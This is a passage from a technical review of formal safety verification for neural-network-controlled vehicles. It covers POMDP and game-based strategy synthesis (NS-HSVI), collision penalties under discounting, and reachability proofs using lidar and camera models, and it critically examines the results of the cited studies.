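The second case study is VCAS, the aircraft collision-avoidance system. Another aircraft climbs steadily at 30 feet per second. Each of the system's nine networks has 16 hidden units and takes as input the difference in altitude, the climb rate of the pilot's aircraft and the time remaining until the two paths cross. The reward is zero except for a penalty of 1,000 if the aircraft are within 100 feet vertically when their paths cross.

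Computation took between 2 and 40 minutes. Some starting points would have led to a near collision, but under the computed strategy the vehicle changed course and narrowly avoided it. The strategy followed the networks' advice at most a third of the time in the version with 15 possible accelerations. Yan and colleagues do not consider this a fault in the advice, because many different accelerations led to the same best value.

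The upper bound was 0 in every run, and the lower bound was between −0.07 and −1.24. In all but one run, the gap between them is wider than the stated accuracy of 0.1. Because every reward is a penalty, the lower bound also limits the chance of a near collision, provided we know the latest time at which one could happen. With the discount factor of 0.75, a penalty of 1,000 shrinks to 56 after ten steps, so a lower bound of −1.23 means a chance of at most about 2 per cent. After twenty steps the penalty shrinks to 3.2, and the same bound allows a chance of up to 39 per cent.

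The team also compared NS-HSVI with SARSOP, a fast solver for POMDPs with finitely many states. A car that starts from a few exact points can reach only finitely many positions in a given number of moves. For the small area without obstacles, they listed all the positions reachable in four moves and in six, and gave each list to SARSOP as a finite problem. SARSOP was faster because it doesn't have to handle polygons.

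They then shifted the starting points slightly, as a measurement error would, and averaged the lower bounds over 100 such shifts. For SARSOP, each shifted point took the value of the nearest listed position. The results depended heavily on the list's length, because four moves can be too few to reach the parking spot. For small shifts, NS-HSVI's bounds were as good as SARSOP's or better, since each of its backups covers a whole region around a particle. Region beliefs did at least as well as particle beliefs in every case.

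This comparison favours NS-HSVI on robustness, but it covers only one small problem, in which the car can get from any cell to any other in at most six moves. It also measures guaranteed reward rather than how often a displaced car parks.

### A high reward is not a low risk

To study collisions, Yan and colleagues placed an obstacle in the small area and tried two penalties for hitting it. With a penalty of 1,000, the best strategy could move the vehicle up from every starting point, even at the risk of hitting the obstacle. With a penalty of 5,000, all the paths they generated avoided it.

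An invented example with the same rewards shows how this happens. A car is equally likely to be at any of three points that give the same percept, so it must take the same first action from all of them. Going straight up reaches the parking spot in three moves from two of the points, but from the third the first move enters the obstacle. A detour avoids the obstacle from all three points and takes four moves.

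| Penalty | Value of going straight up | Value of the detour |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2,560 − 800/3 = 2,293 | 2,048 |
| 5,000 | 2,560 − 4,000/3 = 1,227 | 2,048 |

With the lower penalty, the optimal strategy is to take a one-in-three chance of a collision to save one move. The higher penalty changes the decision, but only because the risk is so large. A penalty of 5,000 one step ahead is discounted to 4,000, and saving a move is worth 512, so the shortcut is better whenever the chance of a collision is below 12.8 per cent. At exactly 12.8 per cent, the shortcut and the detour are both worth 2,048, so no bound on the discounted reward, however tight, can distinguish between them.

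The penalty weakens further the later a collision occurs. With a discount factor of 0.8, a penalty of 5,000 incurred after ten steps counts as 537, or about 11 per cent of its full value (0.8¹⁰). An engineer could raise the penalty, but the amount needed depends on how soon a collision might occur and how much time the risky route saves, which are usually unknown before the problem is solved.

Yan and colleagues reply that a strategy synthesised this way can afterwards be shown to avoid the unsafe parts of the state space. This is a fair answer for a given starting belief. In the region example above, the rectangle the car reaches by drifting lies entirely inside their obstacle, where both coordinates are between 1 and 2, so a program that tracked the regions would immediately reject the move. But the check covers only the starting positions in the belief, and only the moments between moves.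 If it fails, the engineer has to change the penalty and solve the problem again, without knowing whether a safe strategy exists.

### Bounding the probability itself

The alternative is to drop the discount and maximise the probability of parking without a collision. If that probability is at least 99 per cent, the chance of a collision is at most 1 per cent. *Sound Heuristic Search Value Iteration for Undiscounted POMDPs with Reachability Objectives* (Ho, Feather and colleagues, 2024) adapts the same kind of search to this goal. The paper points out that a discount can make a probability look arbitrarily small. With a factor of 0.8, a strategy that is certain to park in twelve moves would score only 0.07.

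Without a discount, the original search can run for ever, because the allowed gap $\varepsilon\gamma^{-t}$ no longer grows with depth and the search can get stuck in loops. In the parking bay, waiting at b = 0.5 leads back to b = 0.5 with the same upper bound, so the search may select waiting again and again. Ho and colleagues store the beliefs as a graph, so that the search can detect when it returns to one, and periodically recompute the upper bounds over the whole graph. Their algorithm produces valid lower and upper bounds and beat earlier methods on almost all their benchmarks. They prove that the lower bound converges to the true probability under certain conditions. But the method requires finitely many states. The parking problem can be converted into that form, but a problem in which the car's speed varies generally can't be.

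Two papers from 2026 work with continuous states, and both attach conditions to their guarantees. *REBA* (2026) plans on a finite version of the continuous problem, partly learned from data. Its theorem states that the real probability of success is at least the planned one minus three terms, for failures in learning, errors in the learned probabilities and detail lost in the simplification. If the planned probability is 95 per cent and each term is 2 per cent, the guarantee is 89 per cent. The theorem also requires every strategy considered to finish within a bounded number of steps on average, which excludes any that waits indefinitely. The experiments use measured proxies for the three terms, so the resulting figures are estimates, not guaranteed bounds.

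*Safety-critical Control Under Partial Observability* (2026) bounds the risk between one measurement and the next. If that risk is at most $\delta$, the chance of staying safe through $M$ measurements is greater than $(1-\delta)^M$. To keep the total risk below 1 per cent over 100 measurements, the risk in each interval must be no more than about 1 in 10,000. The proof assumes that a belief that is safe before a measurement is still safe after it. This can fail if a surprising reading shifts most of the probability into the unsafe area. The paper reports that this never happened in its simulations and experiments, which supports the assumption but does not prove it.

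### Larger networks and larger problems

NS-HSVI needs the perception partition before it can start, and computing the partition exactly is slow. In *PREMAP*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) compute polygons guaranteed to lie inside a preimage and others guaranteed to contain it. They tested this on a network with two hidden layers of 10 ReLUs that assigns positions in a two-by-two area to four parking lots. An exact method took 53 minutes per lot on average and produced 13 polygons, while PREMAP took just over a second and produced four. On average, the area of its inner polygons was 94.5 per cent of the true area, and that of its outer polygons was 108.1 per cent. For the VCAS networks, the inner approximation took 11 seconds instead of 106 minutes.

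The percept is unknown in the strip between the inner and outer polygons, which has an area equal to nearly 14 per cent of a parking lot. NS-HSVI assumes one definite percept at every position, so it can't use such a map without changes. Yan and colleagues list approximate preimages as future work. Narrower strips and larger networks require more polygons. For a controller with two layers of 256 units, Zhang and colleagues needed 677 polygons and almost ten minutes to cover 75 per cent of a preimage from inside.

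*Neural Value Iteration* (You, Çakır and colleagues, 2026) addresses the number of states instead. An alpha-vector for a trillion states is too long to store, so the method trains a neural network to represent each alpha-vector and carries out the backups on the networks. The 2025 preprint leaves better scaling in continuous domains to future work. A trained network can also overestimate a plan's value, so unless its error is bounded, the result is not a guaranteed lower bound like the one NS-HSVI provides.

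Yan and colleagues have extended their approach to games against other road users, under similar restrictions on perception and motion. Kwiatkowska, a co-author of both NS-HSVI and PREMAP, still listed scaling to complex networks among the major open challenges in *Provable guarantees for data-driven policy synthesis* (2025).

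## Other road users modelled as opponents

Only the car moves in the parking problem. A modeller could add a pedestrian as part of the environment, for example by assuming that someone at the kerb steps out with probability 0.05 at each time step. NS-HSVI could still solve the problem, but its guarantee would depend on that assumed probability.

### Why a measured probability may not last

Such a figure comes from watching people near cars that drive in a particular way, and people may behave differently around cars that drive differently. Soni and Fox (2026), in *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, had 27 volunteers each walk across the path of a small self-driving vehicle 20 times. The vehicle moved at no more than 0.2 metres per second, and a passenger could cut its power at any moment. It hit nobody, but the passenger made three emergency stops. The volunteers involved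 in those stops said afterwards that they had been testing the passenger on purpose, and would have been less aggressive without this safety feature.

Three incidents are weak evidence, but they illustrate the problem. Soni and Fox argue that if a car always yields, pedestrians learn to push in front of it. Their experiment did not include such a car, so it can't show how strong the effect is. In *Encoding Defensive Driving as a Dynamic Nash Game* (2020), Chiu, Fridovich-Keil and Tomlin object more generally that probabilistic safety constraints usually rest on strong assumptions about distributions and ignore how road users respond to one another.

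The alternative is to assign no probabilities to the pedestrian's choices. The modeller lists the movements a pedestrian can make and looks for a strategy for the vehicle that does well against any sequence of them.

### A pedestrian who sees everything

Yan and colleagues (2023) model another road user as the vehicle's opponent in a one-sided partially observable stochastic game. The vehicle has the same parts as in the single-agent model. The opponent has its own finite set of actions and sees everything, including the exact positions, the vehicle's percept and all past actions. Both choose their actions at the same time, so the opponent is uncertain only about what the vehicle is about to do, as *Compact Representation of Value Function in Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (2019) notes for games with finitely many states.

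The opponent tries to minimise the reward that the vehicle tries to maximise. The value of the game is the highest average reward the vehicle can secure whatever the opponent does. This guarantee also holds for a distracted pedestrian who knows nothing about the vehicle's percepts, as long as the model includes that person's movements. With continuous states, the most the vehicle can secure may differ from the lowest average reward the opponent can limit it to, and Yan and colleagues consider only games in which the two are equal.

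### Beliefs about beliefs

Giving the opponent full information also makes the problem easier to solve. Suppose instead that a car and a cyclist approach a junction where a hedge may hide them from each other. The car's best action depends on whether the cyclist has seen it, because she will brake if she has. Her decision depends on whether she thinks the car has detected her. The car must therefore estimate what she believes about it, what she believes about that estimate, and so on without end.

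A fully informed opponent knows the physical state, so the car does not have to estimate what the opponent believes about it. The opponent can also work out the car's belief, because it has seen every percept and action that belief is based on. A single belief over physical states, the car's, is then enough to describe the situation.

When each player observes only part of the state, solvers commonly use an occupancy state, which is a probability distribution over combinations of the physical state and each player's private observations. In a small example in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026), the distribution covers eight combinations of a door and a pair of signals. But if each player receives one of three percepts per step, ten steps produce 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, possible pairs of histories for each physical state.

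Delage, Dibangoye and colleagues (2022), in *HSVI can solve zero-sum Partially Observable Stochastic Games*, gave the first heuristic search of this kind that provably reaches any chosen accuracy in finite time on two-sided games. *An ε-Optimal Sequential Approach for Solving zs-POSGs* (2026) describes the usual reduction as sound in theory but facing a fundamental computational barrier, and its own model has only finitely many states. *Conservative Policy Iteration For Zero-Sum POSGs* (2026) tries to reduce the computation by fixing one player's policy, computing the opponent's best reply and then improving the policy. Yan and colleagues plan to study two-sided games with public observations, which both players see.

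### From a maximum to a max-min

In the single-agent backup, the car picks the action with the highest value. Against an opponent it may do better to choose at random, so the backup looks for the best set of probabilities. If the belief gives weight $\kappa_i$ to each possible state $s_i$, the new value is

$$\max_{p}\; \sum_i \kappa_i \,\min_{a_2}\, \sum_{a_1} p(a_1)\, Q(s_i,a_1,a_2)$$

Here $p(a_1)$ is the probability that the car takes action $a_1$, $a_2$ is the opponent's action, and $Q$ is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the plan that follows. The minimum is inside the sum because the opponent knows the true state and can choose a different action in each state.

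A linear program, which maximises a linear formula subject to linear inequalities, can compute this. For each state, it has a variable $v_i$ that must not exceed the car's expected result against any of the opponent's actions, and it maximises the weighted sum of these variables. *Dynamic Programming for One-Sided Partially Observable Pursuit-Evasion Games* (2016) already used linear programs in this way for finite games.

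In an invented example, a car can pass a parked van on the left or the right. With probability 0.2 a pedestrian is behind the van and can step out on either side. A collision costs 100, and passing on the right always costs 10 because the route is longer. If the car goes left with probability $p$, the program maximises $0.2v_1 + 0.8v_2$ subject to

$$v_1 \le -100p - 10(1-p), \quad v_1 \le -110(1-p), \quad v_2 \le -10(1-p)$$

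The first condition covers a pedestrian who steps out on the left, the second covers one who steps out on the right, and the third covers an empty space behind the van. The best choice is $p = 0.5$, with an expected cost of 15. Against the worst-case pedestrian, always going left has a cost of 20 and always going right has a cost of 30.

Under a fixed-probability model, the car chooses differently. If data suggest that a pedestrian behind the van steps out on each side 5 per cent of the time, the average penalty is 1 for going left and 11 for going right, so the car always goes left. This is better than tossing a coin as long as the data remain accurate. The coin toss works only if the pedestrian can't see the result. Against someone who waits to see which way the car turns, its average penalty is 25, which is higher than the penalty for always going left.

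The rest of the method carries over from the single-agent case. The minimum of finitely many piecewise constant functions is piecewise constant, so the alpha-functions keep their finite form. The search also has the same guarantee, but nearly all of Yan and colleagues' runs reached a time limit before the bounds were close enough.

### Chasing an evader with a poor map

The first case study is a chase in a square with sides of three units. The pursuer uses a network with 14 hidden units to identify which of nine cells it is in. It does not perceive the evader, who knows both players' exact positions. The pursuer receives a reward of 100 for sharing a cell with the evader, and the game then continues. The second case study is a car approaching a pedestrian. The table shows selected results for both.

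| Game | Discount factor | Time | Alpha-functions | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pursuer | 0.7 | 15 min | 184 | 5.07 | 9.18 |
| One pursuer | 0.7 | 120 min | 515 | 5.28 | 6.63 |
| One pursuer | 0.9 | 120 min | 331 | 22.39 | 58.91 |
| One pursuer, coarser network | 0.99 | 3 min | 5 | 34.97 | 35.97 |
| Two pursuers | 0.7 | 120 min | 509 | 14.13 | 39.94 |
| Pedestrian, one starting point | 0.7 | 120 min | 1,928 | 620.54 | 666.67 |
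| Pedestrian, two starting points | 0.7 | 120 min | 2,783 | 526.34 | 666.67 |

With a discount factor of 0.7, one guaranteed capture after eight steps is worth 5.8, which is a reference point for judging how well the single pursuer does. After two hours, the gap between its bounds is still about a quarter of the lower bound, compared with about a millionth in the parking runs. More time helps less and less because each new alpha-function makes the linear programs larger. The first 15 minutes allowed 169 iterations, and the next 105 minutes only 95.

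Yan and colleagues also trained a coarser network to test how poor perception affects the pursuer. In one simulation, the pursuer starts in the central cell but perceives itself to be in a corner. Its available moves depend on its perceived position, so it never visits some parts of the area, and the evader hides there. Modelling the opponent as fully informed reveals such blind spots without anyone having to guess where they are. The researchers report that the pursuer performs considerably worse with the coarser network. Their simulations support this, but the published bounds are inconclusive because the run with that network used a different discount factor from all the others.

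### A pedestrian at a crossing

In the second case study, the car has 11 possible speeds from 0 to 30 kilometres per hour and can accelerate or brake at 3 metres per second squared. Its network uses the pedestrian's last two positions to classify them as "unlikely", "likely" or "very likely" to cross. At each step, the pedestrian can move towards the road or away from it.

The network usually outputs "unlikely" when the pedestrian is standing still or moving away. It learned this pattern from ordinary pedestrians, but the opponent in the game can exploit the pattern by taking one step back and then crossing. The car's strategy must allow for this, so it can treat the percept only as evidence of where the pedestrian is.

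For the simulations, the team fixed the pedestrian's behaviour as a steady crossing. The computed strategies avoided a crash in many cases, especially when the network recognised the crossing early. From one starting point, the network recognised it much later, and the team could not find a strategy that was always safe. Such a strategy may still exist, because the bounds in these games had not met.

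The bounds are also weaker evidence of safety than they look. The stated reward is −200 for a crash and 0 otherwise, but the published values are positive. They fit a scale on which every step without a crash earns 200, which makes 666.67 the value of never crashing. On that scale, a crash that is sure to happen five steps ahead lowers the value by only 34 if it lasts one step. The lower bound of 620.54 is 46 below the maximum, so it can't rule out such a crash. Yan and colleagues chose starting points from which the car should be able to avoid a crash, so the true value is probably the maximum, but the computation had not proved this after two hours.

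The model's pedestrian moves at 4.5 metres per second, more than three times the normal walking speed of 1.4 metres per second that Soni and Fox give. The pedestrian covers 1.35 metres in each 0.3-second step, but the crash region is only half a metre wide, so the pedestrian can pass through it between two checks. The intended figure may have been 4.5 kilometres per hour, an ordinary walking speed.

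Yan and colleagues say that their method takes a lot of computation because of its operations on polyhedra. To save time, they suggest merging neighbouring polyhedra or planning by random sampling. They see the method as an important baseline for judging the efficiency of later methods, since it works with the network's true decision boundaries. That seems reasonable for small games, though a baseline whose bounds are 25 per cent apart can't be used to detect small errors in a faster method.

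### Choosing each move as it comes

The pursuer can't choose its later actions from bounds at the starting belief, and storing a complete strategy can take a lot of memory. *HSVI-based Online Minimax Strategies for Partially Observable Stochastic Games* therefore computes the bounds in advance and solves one linear program for each player at each step.

The pursuer keeps a belief and one alpha-function, which sets a minimum expected reward for each possible state. The pursuer chooses each move by solving a linear program that preserves this minimum in every state the belief allows. To update the belief, the method assumes that the evader moves at random. A clever evader is unlikely to move this way, but the assumption gives every move some probability, so the evader's true position always stays in the belief. The guarantee depends on the alpha-function, so it holds no matter how the evader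 moves. But the belief can include many states, which makes the linear programs large.

The evader can only infer the pursuer's beliefs, because they depend on the strategy the pursuer expects the evader to use. The evader's computed strategy is nearly the best against a perfect pursuer but doesn't take full advantage of mistakes. In the team's test game, two hours of advance computing gave a lower bound of 5.07 and an upper bound of 6.07, so the pursuer's strategy secures at least 5.07, which could be up to 1 below the best possible.

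### When every movement looks unsafe

A hostile pedestrian makes the bound safe, but the bound may allow the car very little. Suppose someone stands 1 metre from the car's path and can step into it within $t = 0.7$ seconds at walking speed. If the car brakes at a rate $a$ from speed $v$, it needs a distance of $v^2/2a$ to stop. To be safe throughout its approach, it must be able to get past in time whenever it is too close to stop. Ignoring the car's length and reaction time, this requires

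$$\frac{v^2}{2a} \le vt, \quad \text{or} \quad v \le 2at$$

With the case study's braking of 3 metres per second squared, the limit is about 15 kilometres per hour. Emergency braking at 8 metres per second squared would raise it to about 40 kilometres per hour. If the pedestrian runs at 4.5 metres per second, the limit with braking of 3 metres per second squared falls to about 5 kilometres per hour. If the pedestrian stands at the edge of the car's path, no speed is safe.

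In the extreme case, the planner judges every way forward unsafe and the robot stops, which roboticists call the freezing robot problem. *Human Robot Pacing Mismatch* (2024) argues that the trouble starts before the robot stops, for example when a car creeps across an intersection. *Strategically Robust Game Theory via Optimal Transport* (Lanzetti, Fricker and colleagues, 2025) shows the same effect in a game between a car and a family waiting to cross. If each side protects itself against anything the other might do, the car stops and the family keeps waiting. If the car instead keeps its speed because it expects the family to wait, it does well only as long as nobody crosses.

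They address this by guarding against the worst behaviour within a chosen distance of what each side expects. With a suitable distance, the car slows down and the family waits. Chiu and colleagues instead treat other road users as dangerous only for a limited initial period, as if they were briefly distracted. A modeller could also exclude movements that nobody would reasonably expect. In each case the car can make more progress because the guarantee covers less behaviour, and the optimisation can't determine how much is acceptable to leave out.

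Soni and Fox go further by having the vehicle bargain with the pedestrian. In their model, both sides become more likely to yield as they get closer, but neither is ever certain to. The researchers recorded 572 moments at which the two were on course to collide, and the pedestrian eventually went first in 57 per cent of these. The model fitted the volunteers' choices best when it treated a collision, or the discomfort of a near miss, as equivalent to losing only three seconds. The figure is probably this low because the vehicle was very slow and had an emergency stop. The vehicle's threat makes pedestrians yield only because the vehicle sometimes refuses to, so a worst-case proof that allows the pedestrian to keep walking could not certify this controller as collision-free.

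## Computing reachable positions through a model of the sensor

A game solver looks for the best strategy against an opponent, but often an engineer has already trained a controller and only wants to know which states the car can reach with it from a given set of starting states. These states form the reachable set. If none of them is a collision, the car is safe in the model.

As in any set-based proof, the verifier starts with the set of possible states and computes the sets of possible sensor readings, network outputs and next states in turn. It can use bound propagation to compute the outputs from the readings, but it needs a model of the sensor to compute the readings from the states.

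In the earlier example, the parking car starts in the second column at a height between 0.85 and 0.95, and moves up if it is below the learned border at 0.9 and left if it is above. If it starts below the border, it ends between heights 1.85 and 1.90. If it starts above, it ends in the first column, between 0.90 and 0.95, or between 1.90 and 1.95 if it drifts. If its horizontal position is also uncertain, the reachable set after one step consists of three rectangles, and the next step starts from all three. This result is exact because the verifier uses the border's exact location.

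The calculation does not use probabilities. It treats a drift as possible whether it happens 20 or 40 per cent of the time, so a reachability proof about the parking car would still hold on a wet surface that made drifting more common. But the proof fails if any path leads to a collision, however unlikely that path is.

### How a safe car fails its proof

Consider a car whose only state is its distance x from the centre of its lane, in metres. It starts within 0.2 of the centre and must stay within 1. The sensor's error is at most 0.04, the network passes the reading on unchanged, and at each step the controller moves the car back by half the reading. If e is the sensor error, the new position is

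$$x' = x - \tfrac{1}{2}(x+e) = \tfrac{1}{2}x - \tfrac{1}{2}e$$

The car halves its distance from the centre at every step, give or take 0.02, so it is plainly safe.

A verifier that uses interval arithmetic reasons differently. The position lies between −0.2 and 0.2, so the reading lies between −0.24 and 0.24 and the correction between −0.12 and 0.12. Adding the correction to the position gives a range from −0.32 to 0.32. Both the reading and the network's output have exactly the right ranges. The mistake comes in the last sum, which allows a car on the far right to steer further right. The next step starts from the wider range and repeats the mistake:

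| Step | Furthest the car can be from the centre | Verifier's bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 m | 0.20 m |
| 1 | 0.12 m | 0.32 m |
| 2 | 0.08 m | 0.50 m |
| 3 | 0.06 m | 0.77 m |
| 4 | 0.05 m | 1.18 m |

At step 4 the bound passes 1 metre and the proof fails.

A common remedy is to split the starting range into pieces and verify each one separately. With 100 pieces, the bound stays below 1 metre until step 8, which is four steps longer than without splitting but takes a hundred times the computation. Splitting does not reduce the sensor error, which adds new slack to the bound at every step.

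Keeping the formula works much better. A verifier that stores the new position as half the old one, plus at most 0.02, computes the exact figures in the table's middle column. After one step the car is within 0.12 of the centre, which is inside the range it started from. It therefore stays within 0.12 at every later step and never leaves its lane.

For a real car, the formula includes sines, cosines and the network itself, so a verifier can only approximate it. The accuracy of the approximation depends heavily on the sensor.

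### Lidar readings as straight-line formulas

A lidar beam that meets a wall at 60 degrees from the perpendicular travels twice the car's distance from the wall. As long as the beam's direction stays fixed and it hits the same wall, its reading is a linear function of the car's position. *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controlled Autonomous Systems* (Sun, Khedr and Shoukry, 2018) used this fact to divide a flat area with straight-sided obstacles into regions where each beam hits the same surface from every position in the region.

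To find the borders of these regions, the method draws a line from each corner of each obstacle, backwards along each beam direction, until it meets something. When a robot crosses that line, the beam jumps from one surface to another. Sun and colleagues obtained 137 regions with 12 corners and 8 beams, and 142,487 regions with 298 beams, which took under a minute and a half.

Their method then treats each region as a node in a graph. (If the state includes other quantities, such as speed, the method divides those into small cells too.) It first assumes that the robot can get from any node to any other. A solver removes each link that the network's commands rule out, and the method works backwards from the obstacles, marking every node that could lead to one. The robot is safe if it starts at any unmarked position. Some marked positions may also be safe, because a link remains if even one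 position in the first region can lead to the second.

Analysing the network takes far longer than drawing the map. For a network with two layers of 40 ReLUs, finding which combinations of ReLUs could be on or off together took between 54 and 216 seconds for each of eight regions. At 100 seconds each, 142,487 regions would take about 165 days on one computer. Deeper networks can take longer even with fewer units. For one region, a single-layer network of 102 units took 43 seconds, while a three-layer network of 62 units took three and a half hours.

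The lidar must also keep pointing in the same direction, which works for a hovering drone that never turns but not for a car. As with the parking model, the safety condition applies only at the end of each step.

### A racing car in a corridor

In *Verifying the Safety of an Autonomous Racing Car* (2020), Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues modelled a lidar that turns with the car. The car has 45 centimetres between its axles and drives down a corridor and around a right-angled bend at up to 2.4 metres per second. Its lidar measures 1,081 distances over 270 degrees. They trained networks to steer the car ten times a second using 21, 41 or 61 of those distances. They wanted to prove that a car starting anywhere in a strip 20 centimetres wide would stay at least 0.3 metres from the walls for 7 seconds, or 70 steps.

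Once the heading can change, a small uncertainty about it can cause a large uncertainty in a reading. If a wall is 1 metre away, a beam at 75 degrees from the perpendicular measures 3.86 metres, and turning the car by one degree can increase that to 4.13 metres. The same turn changes the reading of a beam pointed straight at the wall by less than a millimetre. Near a corner, a beam might hit either of two walls, and the verifier has to follow each possibility separately. If three beams could each hit either wall independently, there are eight cases to follow.

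Ivanov and colleagues used Verisig, a tool that rewrites the network as equations of the same kind as those for the car's motion. A second tool, Flow*, then computes the reachable set and stores it as polynomials with an interval for the remaining error. To limit that error, the team divided the starting strip into pieces 0.5 centimetres wide, and reduced the width to 0.2 or 0.1 centimetres if the proof failed. The network took only about a tenth of the computing time, and most of the rest was spent on the models of the car and the lidar.

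Verisig proved seven of the twelve 21-beam networks safe, timed out on four and crashed on the last. It finished neither of the 61-beam networks. The paper's headline figure of about 40 beams is based on one network with 41 beams and two layers of 64 units. For that network, the researchers divided the 20-centimetre strip into 100 pieces, and verification took more than three hours per piece on average. They stopped the runs for two pieces that were unfinished after 24 hours, so 4 millimetres of the strip have no proof.

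The team also drove the real car ten times with each of the 21-beam networks, in a corridor with the same dimensions as the model. They did this once with covers on most of the reflective surfaces and once without. Adding up their results by the outcome of verification gives:

| Result of verification | Networks | Runs without a crash, with covers | Runs without a crash, no covers |
|---|---|---|---|
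| Proof with 0.5 cm pieces | 5 | 46 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
| Proof only with 0.2 cm pieces | 2 | 18 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| No proof | 5 | 45 of 50 | 29 of 50 |

In the runs with covers, the networks without a proof did just as well in total as those with one, so the runs can't show what a proof adds. The totals therefore don't support the conclusion Ivanov and colleagues draw from these runs, that verification correlates strongly with safe driving.

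Without covers, 44 of 120 runs ended in a crash. A beam that strikes a shiny surface at an angle bounces away, and the lidar detects nothing there. The crashes don't contradict the proofs, because the proofs assume a model without such readings.

The two networks that needed narrower pieces did worst by far, which fits the researchers' suggestion that such networks react more sharply to small changes in their input. But the choice of training algorithm explains the results at least as well. In the runs without covers, the six networks trained with one algorithm finished 54 of 60 safely, while the six trained with the other finished 22 of 60. The first group includes the network on which Verisig crashed, which finished nine of its ten runs safely.

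These limits apply to one tool in 2020 and may not hold for verification tools in 2026. The paper also suggests avoiding long calculations by using the structure of the track. If the bends are identical and the car always leaves one bend inside the range from which the proof for the next bend starts, a proof about one bend covers any number of laps.

### Positions that give the same picture

A camera image changes in jumps because it has finitely many pixels. In *Verification of Camera-Based Autonomous Systems*, Habeeb, Deka and colleagues use this to find regions throughout which a simulated drone's camera records exactly the same image. The simulated scene is made of coloured triangles.

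The drone's camera has a focal length of 35 millimetres and a sensor 25 millimetres wide with 49 pixels across, so each pixel is about half a millimetre wide. By similar triangles, a point 10 metres away stays within one pixel while the camera moves up to

$$\frac{0.51}{35} \times 10\ \text{m} \approx 15\ \text{cm}$$

sideways. In the team's simulated camera, the image depends only on which pixel each corner of each triangle falls in. A region of identical images is therefore one where no corner changes pixel, and a finite list of inequalities describes it.

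The verifier needs to run the network only once for each region, since every position in the region gives the same image and so the same command. It doesn't need to analyze the network's internals, so the network can be of any size and type. It then moves the whole region as commanded, checks for obstacles in the space the region sweeps through, and divides the result into new regions. The drone advances by at least a minimum distance each time, so the procedure always finishes.

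The drawback is the number of regions. If 100 corners lie about 10 metres away, the borders of the regions are on average only 1.5 millimetres apart. For an image 1,920 pixels wide instead of 49, the average falls to about 0.04 millimetres. Habeeb and colleagues started from a 1-centimetre cube, with a target less than 10 metres away. Their faster version, which groups regions that lead to the same command, proved scenes with up to 636 edges safe within 40 minutes. For a scene with 786 edges, they had to shrink the starting region to a quarter of its volume.

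The same regions help find crashes. In seven scenes where crashes were rare, half an hour of simulation from random starting points found none, while a search by regions found between one and twelve in each. Where crashes were common, random simulation found more than the search by regions.

Different positions produce identical images largely because the simplified camera moves each triangle's corners to the corners of pixels before colouring it in. In a real camera, a pixel collects light from everything in its field of view, so its brightness changes gradually as an edge crosses it. The regions of positions that produce identical images would therefore be far smaller, even without sensor noise.

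### A range for every pixel

If there are too many images to list, a verifier can store a range of brightness for each pixel. Suppose a straight edge between black and white crosses a row of three pixels as the car moves sideways. If the edge's position is rounded to the nearest pixel, there are four possible images, with zero, one, two or three white pixels. The ranges let each pixel take any of 256 values independently, which allows nearly 17 million images. A proof may fail because of an image that the camera could never record.

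Yang and Rinard (2019), in *Correctness Verification of Neural Networks*, used such ranges to bound a network's error. They cut the possible camera positions into small tiles, found the range of every pixel for each tile and had a solver bound the network's output. If the true position in a tile lies between $l$ and $u$, and the network's estimate between $l'$ and $u'$, the error is at most

$$\max(u'-l,\; u-l')$$

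For a tile from 10.0 to 10.1 and estimates from 9.7 to 10.6, this gives 0.6.

The network estimates a camera's offset and angle on a simulated road from a greyscale image of 32 by 32 pixels. The calculation covered 960,000 tiles and took about 15 hours on 40 processors. On a road where the side line is 50 units from the centre line, the estimated offset is never wrong by more than 12.66 units. Sampling found an error of 9.12 units, so the true maximum is between 9.12 and 12.66. For 99 per cent of the positions, the bound is below 2.65 units.

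Yang and Rinard bound the network's error but don't compute how a vehicle relying on it would move. Their bounds could still replace the assumed sensor error in the lane example. If 50 units represent 3.5 metres, the error is at most 0.89 metres overall and at most 0.19 metres in 99 per cent of positions. With an error of up to 0.89 metres, repeated half-corrections keep the car within 0.89 metres of the centre, just inside its limit of 1 metre. With an error of up to 0.19 metres, the car stays within 0.2 metres, provided it never enters the other 1 per cent of positions, which can be checked using the reachable set.

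In *Interval Image Abstraction for Verification of Camera-Based Autonomous Systems*, Habeeb, D'Souza and colleagues use pixel ranges to compute where a vehicle can go. For each region the vehicle might occupy, their tool computes the range of values each pixel can take and passes these ranges to α,β-CROWN, which returns every command the network could give. The tool follows each command and checks the space the vehicle would cross for obstacles. If it finds a collision, it traces the colliding positions back, divides them into smaller regions and recomputes their images to see whether any real path leads to the collision. As a last resort, it uses regions in which every position produces the same image. The researchers prove that, given enough time, the tool reports "safe" exactly when every path in the simulated scene is safe.

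The new tool can handle much larger scenes. For one with 5,187 edges, the older tool spent more than nine hours on the starting cube alone and found only some of its regions. The new tool computed the cube's pixel ranges in three minutes and proved the whole route safe in 48 minutes. The largest scene has 95,850 edges and took about 76 hours. In a few small scenes, the new tool was much slower than the older one. In one with 39 edges, it raised three false alarms and needed more than three hours to rule them out and finish a proof that took the older tool two minutes.

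The proofs for the largest scenes depend little on the network. In each region, the tool considers three commands (left, straight and right) and drops those that the pixel ranges rule out. In a scene with 68,400 edges, built from map data of London, it examined 403 regions and ruled out no commands, so the drone would have been safe there with any network, even one that chose commands at random. In the largest scene, the tool ruled out a total of five commands across 397 regions. The smaller proofs do depend on the network. In several of them, the pixel ranges left only one possible command in each of 12 regions.

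Those routes are between 6.5 and 10.5 metres long. The researchers also tried five routes of 25.5 metres and stopped each after 20 hours without a result. Verifying a long route in segments may help, and Habeeb and colleagues report that Ivanov's group has since done this for a lidar car on a racetrack. The vehicles Habeeb and colleagues studied, a drone and a warehouse robot, move left and right without turning the camera. A car's camera turns with the car, so its heading would add a dimension to every region.

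### Images without a model of the scene

Each of these methods needs a complete geometric description of the surroundings. One way to avoid this is to start from a real photograph and calculate how it would change if the camera moved. This calculation needs only the camera's optics if the camera purely rotates, but a sideways movement also requires the distance to everything in view. The photograph also contains no information about surfaces hidden behind other objects. Yang and Rinard note that earlier proofs about such transformations show only that a network's answer stays the same for images close to the original, not that the answer is right.

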